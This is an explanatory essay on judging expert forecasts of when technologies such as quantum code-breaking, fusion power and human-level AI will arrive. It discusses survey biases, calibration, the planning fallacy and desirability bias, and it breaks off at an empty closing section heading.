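# When will a transformative technology arrive? How to weigh technologists' estimates against those of other experts

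## What does an expert's date for a new technology claim?

A timing forecast states when a technological event will happen. Governments, companies and investors rely on such forecasts to decide what to build, replace or regulate, and how soon. Technologists, the people who build a technology or do research on it, often give different dates from economists, engineers in neighbouring fields, and people who forecast on many subjects and track their accuracy. Anyone who has to act before the event must decide whose date to use.

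Quantum computing is a current example. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption behind most online banking, medical records and email. In April 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned that hardware specialists thought such a machine could be possible by around 2029 (Ivezic, *Aaronson Warns*, 2026). Google had just made 2029 its deadline for replacing the vulnerable encryption. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the deadline because he thinks the ability to change encryption is always worth having, but he did not expect a useful quantum computer "anywhere near that year".

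It matters who is right, because thieves can copy encrypted data now and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Suppose a hospital sends a record in 2026 that has to stay private for ten years. If the computer arrives in 2029, a thief with a copy can read the record for seven of those years. If it arrives in 2040, the record no longer needs to be private. Nobody can protect a copy that has already been stolen, as Membrey pointed out in *AI and encryption* (2026). He works for a company that builds quantum-resistant encryption into its product, so he has an interest in making the threat seem urgent, but his point is true regardless.

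Hurrying also has drawbacks. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) described an article he had been drafting for months, which advised engineers to take their time redesigning their protocols around the larger quantum-resistant signatures. He abandoned that advice when 2029 replaced 2035 as the date to plan for, and now wants engineers to fit the large signatures into slots designed for small ones. The US standards body NIST plans to phase out the old encryption after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Britain's deadline for high-priority systems is January 2031, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* of December 2026.

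### The milestone

A date means little until the forecaster defines the milestone it refers to. In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson (2026) lists "When is Q-Day?" among questions with confused premises, because it presupposes a single day on which quantum computers become able to break all of cryptography. In November 2025 he had called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that keeps its own errors in check, would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election. Shor's algorithm is a quantum method for factoring large numbers, and much of today's encryption is safe only while nobody can factor them. Investors on Twitter took the remark to mean that a sceptic had changed his mind. But Aaronson would have counted a machine that factored 15 into 3 and 5, whereas breaking a standard encryption key means factoring a 617-digit number. He wrote that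 he did not know how long it would take to get from one to the other.

Four milestones are easy to confuse, though decades can separate them: a first demonstration, a version at a price that buyers will pay, wide use, and a visible effect on the economy. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, reported by the physics institute AIP, the company Helion Energy said it was on track to have a commercial fusion plant operating in 2028. The head of the government's fusion programme spoke of pilot plants in the 2030s, though he added that some approaches could be quicker. In a 2026 industry survey, 71% of fusion companies expected a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*. KeyFacts Energy reported in the same year that the energy analysts at Wood Mackenzie had so far included no fusion power in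 their main forecast of electricity supply. That forecast could be compatible with the companies' dates, because a single working plant would hardly register in a country's electricity supply, and fusion might work but stay too expensive for most buyers.

Experts' dates for artificial intelligence also depend on the milestone, even when the same people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel of AI experts' answers to several questions in one survey that spring. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median year for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical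 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that could do the same work only at a higher cost would be a demonstration and would not count. Full automation of labour is further off still, since employers must also adopt the machines. AI researchers moved their estimate for that from 2164 to 2116 between surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

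A technology can arrive long before it has much effect on the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and the AI specialists gave 62%. Even the moderate scenario included AI that completes coding tasks that would take a human five days. Yet the median respondent in every group expected US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2%. Some economists explained their caution by citing electrification, cars and personal computers, which raised productivity decades after they had spread. An economist who expects little economic change by 2030 may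 therefore agree with an engineer who expects very capable AI by then.

### Why one year is not enough

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of happening by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. A newspaper would probably print "2045", her median date, by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. The median alone doesn't show how lopsided her forecast is. She assigns a 40% chance to the fifteen years before 2045 and another 40% to the forty-five years after it. She also leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2090 or never.

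A second forecaster might give 1% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 99% by 2060. His median is also 2045, but the hospital with its ten-year secret should worry much more about the first forecast. This early risk is central to Valsorda's case. He argues only that nobody outside the field can rule out a code-breaking machine in 2030, and that the decision would stand even if the most likely outcome were no such machine in his lifetime. Cryptographers work to very strict standards. A reviewer once objected, rightly in Valsorda's view, to a scheme that left an attacker one chance in 537 million. By that measure, a 10% risk is enormous. For an investor who needs a product to sell by 2040, however, the middle of the distribution matters more than its early tail.

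Real forecasts can be as wide as the invented one. By December 2024, 99 people had answered *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance that such a computer would factor any one of a published list of challenge numbers by 2032, a 50% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2053. By mid-2025 the median had moved to March 2035, after a Google researcher cut his estimate of the hardware needed from 20 million quantum bits (qubits) to one million.

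Conditions also get lost when a forecast shrinks to a year. The AGI date of 2050 answers the question of when, supposing that it happens before 2100 at all, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The year with an even chance would then fall in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

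Verbal forecasts are even harder to interpret than years. Hickman recounts in *How Not To Predict The Future* that in the 1960s Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to turn phrases from intelligence reports into numbers. "Probable" meant 30% to one analyst and 80% to another. People also interpreted Aaronson's "live possibility" in different ways. He later explained that he meant roughly that he was not confident it wouldn't happen.

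### Checking a forecast

If a forecaster gives probabilities, others can check them later. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. If the invented forecaster's milestone arrives in 2029, that doesn't refute her, because events with a 10% chance do happen.

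The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 9% scores (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83 and a forecast of 25% scores 0.56. Both forecasters thought the event unlikely, but the one who gave it a higher probability gets a better score. If the event does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.06.

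Under this rule, exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 25% chance can expect an average score of 0.19 by saying 25% and 0.21 by saying 9%. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on one shared set of questions, the median answer of superforecasters, people whose records are among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111, and the public's median answer scored 0.145. Missing every outcome by 33 and 38 percentage points respectively would give the same scores, so even very good forecasters are far from certainty.

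A timing forecast gives several such tests, one for each date, but the later ones come too late to help anyone choose an adviser now.

### From the inside and from the outside

Forecasters take the inside view when they reason from the details of the case, such as which parts work, which problems remain, and how long each will take to solve. They take the outside view when they set those details aside and ask how similar cases turned out. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues note in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) that people tend to neglect outside-view evidence when the inside-view evidence is vivid. Someone who remembers the old joke that quantum computers have been ten years away for thirty years is taking an outside view, which gives them a reason to doubt any early date.

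Extending a trend line is a similar method, since it also ignores the engineering. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2022) extrapolated past gains in the number and reliability of qubits and estimated a less than 5% chance of a machine able to break a standard 2048-bit key before 2039, on assumptions its authors considered generally optimistic. The 26 experts surveyed by Piani (2025) in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave much higher odds, putting the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at between 28% and 49%. The trend line may have misled partly because researchers kept finding ways to break a key with fewer qubits, which hardware data doesn't capture.

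In AI, extrapolating trends gave better forecasts than the cautious experts did. Aaronson recalls in *Above my pay grade* that he used to listen to the experts who explained how hard the problems were, and to discount the enthusiasts who plotted computing power and looked for the year it would pass a crude estimate of the human brain's. An outside view, which ignores how the technology works, can therefore be optimistic as well as sceptical. Comparing a technology with past promises tends to give a late date, while extending a steep curve may give an early one.

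### Who might know

Technologists know things that have not been published, such as which experiments failed, which obstacle was overcome last month and which published result nobody can repeat. In quantum computing this advantage may be growing. Aaronson expects that researchers will at some point stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, as physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission by 1940, and he thinks it possible that they already have. But even someone who knows the field well may be unable to say when a technology will arrive. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that practical quantum computing was perhaps twenty years off, and several quantum companies lost 40% or more of their market value. Aaronson replied that he knew far more about the subject than Huang and still could not say whether Huang was right. He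 was confident about what the machines would be good for, and he thought many start-ups had misled their investors about that.

An adjacent expert knows about something else the outcome depends on, such as costs, regulation or a neighbouring science. Valsorda says he does not follow all the physics, but he knows how slowly the world replaces its encryption and how much risk its users can bear. Economists know how long firms took to reorganise around earlier inventions, and energy analysts know how cheap a power plant must be before anyone orders a second one. These experts have little to add on whether a first demonstration will work, but their knowledge matters more when the milestone is closer to wide use.

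Generalist forecasters have practice at making predictions on many subjects, seeing the results and learning how far to trust their own confidence. The institute's economic study counted people as superforecasters if they had reached the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, or had been very accurate on a public forecasting site. Most technologists never get such feedback about dates, since a given technology arrives only once. Wintle and colleagues attribute the good record of weather forecasters and chess players to regular tasks with constant feedback, and report that years of experience and professional standing typically do not predict who judges well under uncertainty. The public lacks both the practice and the technical knowledge, but people know what they would buy, use or put up with, which is relevant to adoption.

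### Bias and information

An adviser's dates can be flawed in two ways. They can be biased, meaning too early or too late on average. Builders' dates might be too early because builders underestimate how long their own projects take, or because people who expect a technology soon are more likely to choose to work on it. An adviser's dates can also carry little information, meaning they do not help anyone predict which technologies will arrive sooner than others.

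Suppose three technologies arrive in 2010, 2020 and 2030. One adviser had predicted 2000, 2010 and 2020, and another had predicted 2020 for all three. The second adviser has no bias on average, but those predictions are useless for deciding which technology to prepare for first. The first adviser predicted every date ten years too early, so anyone who knew this could have added ten years to get the exact dates.

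Something like this happened to Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for many years. Hickman writes that Koehler did badly on questions about China in a forecasting tournament and better on Africa, where he had never worked. After what Koehler called "some serious de-biasing work", his forecasts on China caught up. This is only one case, but it shows why an expert with a poor forecasting record may still know the subject well.

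Correcting an expert's date is harder than adding ten years to it. The correction requires a record of past dates from the same kind of adviser, and if the technology has never existed, those dates have to be for other technologies. They may also come mostly from experts with unusual views, if those are the ones who speak up. Averaging several advisers' dates doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. Still, if fusion companies turn out to have promised their plants too early, that is a reason to move their dates back, but it is little evidence of whether the company with the earliest date is the most likely to finish first.

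## How much do we know about what experts believe?

We can't correct experts' estimates of when a technology will arrive until we know what they are, and most experts have never published one. The evidence can be thin even when people have tried to collect every prediction, as they have for human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gathered public predictions in 2012, and AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and effects of human-level AI, later added to the list. AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015) gives a total of around 1,300 predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) repeats this figure as the count for 2018, but AI Impacts had collected all of them by 2015.

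Of the 1,300 predictions, 888 were answers to a single informal online poll. Only 65 were statements made outside surveys, in places such as articles, books and interviews. The surveys also varied in quality. AI Impacts lists one in which a blogger polled his readers, one that informally questioned miscellaneous conference-goers, and two of people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were presumably already interested in the subject. About 21,800 people published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The field was smaller when MIRI began its list, but nobody could have learned much about what AI researchers in general believed from 65 statements, some of them by futurists. The median date in the statements was 2042, but it was in the early 2030s for futurists and researchers working on general AI, so the answer also depended on who was counted.

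### Who speaks up

Suppose a field has 100 specialists. Twenty expect a technology within 10 years, thirty expect it in 10 to 30 years, and fifty expect it later than that. Those who expect it soon are much more likely to talk about it in public.

| Expected arrival | Specialists | Speak publicly | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| In 10 to 30 years | 30 | 3 | 27 |
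| Later | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 85 |

A journalist who reads everything the specialists have published will find 15 views, 10 of which (67%) are that the technology will arrive within 10 years. Only 20% of all the specialists believe this. Selective reporting has made the published record badly misleading about the field, even though every specialist reported their own view honestly and the journalist missed nothing.

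Collecting more statements doesn't help. In a field of 1,000 specialists who behaved in the same way, the journalist would find 150 views, and 67% of them would still be "within 10 years". The usual margin of error would shrink from about 24 percentage points to about 8, which would make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, object to the same habit among election pollsters, who report the error from random sampling but leave out the error from people not responding. If the journalist knew that half of the first group speak, a tenth of the second and one in twenty-five of the third, he or she could divide by those rates to recover the true numbers, but nobody knows the rates for a real field.

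Early dates are probably over-represented among published predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects human-level AI in a decade has more reason to worry, and so to write about it, than someone who expects it in a century. Publishers also prefer alarming books. Suppose ten authors write about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others probably won't, so only the early dates enter the record. People who compile predictions may also record only one side of a disagreement. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation). The MIRI list includes this as a prediction by Kurzweil but has no prediction from Kapor. People also like to publish views they think are unusual, which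 can favor very late dates as well as very early ones.

Selective reporting should affect surveys less. People usually decide to take part before they see the questions, they answer anonymously, and answering takes minutes, whereas writing a book takes years. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, the dates in the surveys were up to two decades later. AI Impacts estimated that selective reporting made the median date in public statements less than ten years too early. The comparison was rough and did not control for most other differences, but it suggests a smaller distortion than in the invented example.

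Public statements and survey answers still differ. LEAP is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders could still be right, though they have an incentive to impress investors. But people who learn about AI from the news will hear from these leaders far more often than from the median panel member.

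### Michie's poll

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports the oldest known survey on the question, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Sixty-three of them estimated how many years it would be before a computer showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, sixteen chose 20, twenty chose 50, and twenty-six chose more than 50. So 46 of the 63, or 73%, expected to wait 50 years or more, although early AI researchers are famous for promising thinking machines within a generation.

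*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Armstrong wrote on behalf of Kaj Sotala, compared Michie's poll with the MIRI list. The experts who had chosen to publish a date were much more optimistic than those who had answered the poll. The post presented this as some support for the idea that mainstream experts are reliably more pessimistic than the experts the public hears from, but described it as a single data point.

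AI Impacts objected that most of the published predictions came from recent decades, so the comparison mixed up how the experts came to give a date with when they gave it. Restricting the comparison to predictions from the same period would, if anything, have widened the gap, because the earliest published predictions tended to be the most optimistic. But Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the MIRI list has only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

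The poll has its own problems. It offered only five possible answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 or 40 years may have rounded up to 50. Michie's article gives little detail about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. If many of the people approached did not reply, the poll could have its own selection effect. Still, it refutes the claim that all AI researchers of the time expected human-level machines soon, since 46 of them did not. It can't establish how far published dates usually differ from a field's real opinion. That would take many comparisons between polls and published predictions from the same years, for several technologies.

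### How far to trust a large survey

The best-documented attempt to survey a whole field is the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six AI venues in 2022. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. That rate is normal for such a large mailing, but it leaves a lot of doubt about what the whole group believes. If half of the respondents hold some view, the share of the whole group that holds it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, unless we make assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

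That range assumes the worst case, which the researchers took several steps to make unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had little chance to opt in because of their views on dates, though it linked to the earlier surveys, where a curious recipient could have found out more. In a pilot, the researchers offered some people $50 and others nothing. Those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers then offered it to everyone, which gave people with no strong opinions a reason to spend about 16 minutes on the questions. Those who started mostly kept going, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

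The researchers also checked public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps matter only if the people who didn't reply would have given different dates. The researchers found no significant link between most of these characteristics and beliefs about timing, but respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the question about undergraduate study. If they were under-represented to the same degree as people living in Asia, correcting for it would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

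Enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented in the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Even if all of them had given the earliest dates in the survey, removing them would move the median only to what had been the 54th percentile. The shortage of people from industry is more troubling, because they are the most likely to know about unpublished results. We can't tell from job titles and citations whether the industry researchers who ignored the email expected human-level AI sooner than those who answered it.

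### Seventy years between two wordings

The survey's most puzzling result, which was unrelated to who replied, was a 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, the date given earlier for full automation of labour.

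An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. The time employers would need to adopt the machines can't explain the 69-year gap, at least if respondents followed the instructions, because both questions told them to consider feasibility and not adoption. The two questions also probably went to similar kinds of people, because the researchers assigned most questions at random. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

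Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a particular surgeon's working day may make full automation seem further off. In the survey's 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may have imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

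A smaller change to the question also had a large effect on the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The preprint gives the two formats equal weight because it was unclear which was more accurate. The published date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups whose dates were 17 years apart.

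These effects are larger than the error of less than a decade that AI Impacts attributed to selective reporting, and a perfect response rate would not have removed them. They also suggest that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. If so, a survey partly measures how people respond to its questions. In a reanalysis quoted in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Tom Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and calculated that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the respondents' answers as a whole better than the single year 2047 does.

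### What experts think their colleagues believe

Some experts say nothing because nobody has asked them. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked to, meaning the researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. Other experts may have reasons to keep quiet. In 1972, the year of Michie's poll, Michie and nine other AI researchers met at Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work, but said it was too early to speculate about those effects. Powell, in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, argues that this was disingenuous and that they said it partly because of threats to their funding.

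If experts do hide their views, their colleagues should misjudge what the field believes. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) tested how well experts could estimate each other's views. They asked 67 people how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. Each participant also guessed the median answer of the other experts in their own group, and earned more money for accurate guesses.

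| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academic specialists | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts greatly overestimated how sceptical their peers were. Social or professional pressure could explain this. If people who expect digital minds soon are embarrassed to admit it, each will think their view is unusual. Selective reporting would then work in the opposite direction from the example of the 100 specialists, and the published dates would be too late.

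Caviola and Saad offer this as only one possibility. Participants may have believed they knew something their peers did not, or that their peers were too cautious. The survey may also have attracted people who expected digital minds early. If so, the guess of 32% could be about right for the field and the 50% unrepresentative. There is some evidence for this. Most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger and more representative survey, in which 582 AI researchers gave an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. That is ten years later than the estimate from the AI experts in Caviola and Saad's own survey, although the definitions differed slightly.

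The guesses were also suspiciously similar. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, while their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Perhaps most participants had little idea what their colleagues thought and chose a moderately sceptical number. If so, the philosophers' accuracy might have been luck. The forecasters erred in the other direction, but there were only seven of them. Whatever the cause, an expert's claim that "most people in my field think it's decades away" may be unreliable.

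### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Even careful researchers can misdescribe the answers they have collected. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

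The two numbers can be very different. One panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to be impressed enough to call it rapid. She would answer 23%, though she gives rapid progress no chance. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. The vote share he expects on average is also 23%, which in his case equals the probability he gives to rapid progress. If he reported the most likely vote instead, he would answer 0%. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which of these beliefs led to it.

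The institute asked about votes because no instrument can measure whether progress was "rapid", but a future panel can vote on it, which makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts. One of the report's authors used this reasoning to defend presenting the results as probabilities. After readers objected and a blogger called titotal published a detailed account of the error, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The dispute does not affect most of LEAP's survey questions, which are about measurable events.

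### Silence, and "experts expect"

An expert's silence is only weak evidence that they expect a technology late or never. In the example of the 100 specialists, those with early dates are more than twelve times as likely to speak as those with late ones. Even so, 48 of the 85 silent specialists, or 56%, expect to wait more than thirty years, compared with 50% of the whole field, and 12% of the silent ones expect the technology within ten years, compared with 20% of the field. If embarrassment or secrecy keeps people quiet, as Aaronson expects in quantum computing, silence might point to an early date instead. The absence of published warnings in a field also doesn't show that nobody in it is worried.

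A reader who sees a headline that experts expect a technology by some date should ask who the experts were, how many of those invited answered, what event they were forecasting, whether they gave a probability of that event or of something else, and how much they disagreed. In LEAP, about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

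*Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* raises questions like these about an article that said experts, on the whole, think human-level AI will probably arrive in their lifetime. The article relied partly on Metaculus, where anyone can make a forecast, and partly on a group of forecasters whose credentials it did not explain. It also cited the 2023 AI Impacts survey without mentioning the gap between the survey's estimates for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116). That gap affects the claim about lifetimes, because a reader who was 30 at the time of the survey would be 54 in 2047 and 123 in 2116.

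## Why might people who build a technology expect it too soon?

Specialists' dates could be too early even if every specialist in a field answered a survey honestly. People who expect a technology soon are more likely to work on it. Once they do, they may underestimate how long the work will take, want it to succeed, depend on it for money, or overlook what has to happen after the invention leaves the laboratory. Researchers have studied all five mechanisms, but much of the evidence comes from tasks far smaller than inventing something.

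### Who joins the field

A student has good reason to avoid a subject that she thinks will produce nothing in her lifetime. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's predicted date for human-level AI as depending partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. If these other things influence who joins the field, its members will lean towards early dates for reasons unrelated to their expertise. This selection effect would remain even if we heard from everyone in the field.

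Its size depends on how strongly people's views influence their choice of field. Suppose informed people's dates for a technology follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, which means that about two-thirds of them are within 20 years of the average. Suppose also that the average is right. If the most optimistic tenth join the field and nobody else does, their average date will be 35 years too early. (The average of the top tenth of a bell curve is 1.755 standard deviations from the middle, and 1.755 × 20 = 35.)

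People also choose careers based on salaries, supervisors and what they are good at. Suppose the correlation between the arrival date a person expects and their inclination to join the field is only 0.3, where 1 would mean the date decided everything and 0 that it made no difference. If a tenth of people still join, the shift falls to 0.3 × 35, or about 10 years. If only one person in a hundred joins, the shift would be 16 years.

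This kind of selection effect is hard to notice from inside the field. If only the most optimistic tenth of people joined, members' estimates would be unusually close together, with a standard deviation of about 8 years. But if optimism had a correlation of only 0.3 with the inclination to join, the standard deviation would be 19 years, almost the same as among people in general, and the members' average estimate would still be ten years early.

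The calculation is only a rough guide. If informed people expect a technology in 25 years on average, no group can expect it 35 years sooner, because that date has already passed, so real opinions can't follow a bell curve exactly. People also learn after they join. If experience moved everyone's estimate halfway back to the truth, a ten-year error would shrink to five years.

Selection probably depends more on beliefs about the particular technology than on general optimism. Jørgensen and Faugli, in *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, gave a standard optimism test to 14 senior managers at a Norwegian software company, who had also estimated the work a real project would need. The correlation between optimism and the estimates was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, with 25 software engineering students, the student with the most pessimistic test score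 predicted an A in an exam and got a D. These samples are tiny, but they give no support to the idea that asking a field's more pessimistic members would produce realistic dates.

### How long one's own work takes

Of the five mechanisms, the planning fallacy has the best evidence. It is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even though they know that similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. Four still hadn't done so two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students had also predicted when they would hand it in if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met that date.

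The students were probably not just trying to impress the researchers. In a second experiment, students predicted when they would finish a piece of schoolwork and a chore, such as fixing a bicycle. The schoolwork took an average of 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8. On average, students felt 74% sure they would finish it by the date they predicted, but 37% did. Students who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

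A third experiment suggests that the error comes from taking the inside view almost exclusively. When students said their thoughts aloud while making a prediction, 71% of the thoughts were about how they would carry out the project, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about problems they had had before.

Reminding people of the past was not enough to correct this. In a fourth experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline one or two weeks away. Students who first recalled when they had finished similar assignments were still too optimistic. Others also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and describe how that might happen. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. This removed the bias, but their individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8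 days for students who had received no help.

The thesis predictions, by contrast, were badly biased but had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted later dates usually finished later. A supervisor could have made a useful schedule by multiplying every predicted time by 1.6.

The planning fallacy applies less clearly to forecasts about a new technology. Professionals make the same mistake with their own projects. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long overhauls of power station equipment would take, and Jørgensen and Faugli put the average cost overrun of software projects at about 30%. But a specialist who gives a date for a technology is usually forecasting the work of a whole field, most of which other people will do. Students whom Buehler and colleagues asked to predict how long somebody else would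 take over the computer assignment overestimated the time. The planning fallacy is therefore a better reason to doubt a fusion company's date for its own power plant than a physicist's date for fusion power from anyone. Nobody has shown that an error measured over weeks grows in proportion over decades, so we can't assume that a 20-year forecast for a technology should become 33 years, as the thesis students' ratio would imply.

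### Wanting it to happen

Most people who spend a career on a technology want it to exist. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) examined whether such wishes affected forecasts in six Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to those they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The difference shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

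This pattern doesn't prove that people gave high probabilities to developments because they wanted them. People may come to like what they already expect, and a development that many people want may be more likely because they will pay for it.

Ecken and colleagues also studied probabilities, but Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022) tested dates directly in *Probability and desirability of future developments*. They analyzed a large Delphi survey that the European Union used to prepare a research programme. Respondents estimated when various developments would happen and voted for arguments about them. Developments that attracted more votes for being desirable did not get consistently earlier dates, and Cuhls and colleagues called this absence of a desirability bias surprising. Votes about feasibility were associated with the dates. For a question about timing, this result should count for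 more than the six earlier surveys, though a comparison between developments could miss a bias that affects only the people most attached to each one.

AI specialists also differ in what they want. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals, about two-thirds of them academics. Most of the AI safety researchers wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. If people's wishes drive their forecasts, specialists who want a delay should expect the technology later than equally well-informed colleagues who want it soon. This desirability bias could then widen the disagreement in a field without making its median forecast much too early.

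### Money and reputation

A company that promises a product in five years will find it easier to raise money than one that promises it in twenty. By the time the company misses its deadline, its investors may have sold their shares and its founders may have moved on. Researchers who apply for grants are also tempted to promise early results, though less strongly.

The clearest evidence that money distorts forecasts comes from large construction projects. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters may deliberately give early dates and low costs to win political approval. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the forecasts behind decisions to invest in transport projects are usually highly inaccurate and biased. If poor data were the only problem, overly pessimistic and overly optimistic forecasts should roughly cancel out.

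People who give a date to attract money may not believe it, which makes this motive easier to detect than the planning fallacy. The students who knew that researchers would check their predictions were no more cautious, because they already believed what they said. If technologists give later dates when they answer anonymously, or when they are paid for accuracy, their public dates are at least partly salesmanship. If their dates stay the same, they are probably sincere, though they may still be wrong. The effect of reputation is harder to detect this way, since someone who has promised a technology for years may have come to believe the promise.

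### After the laboratory

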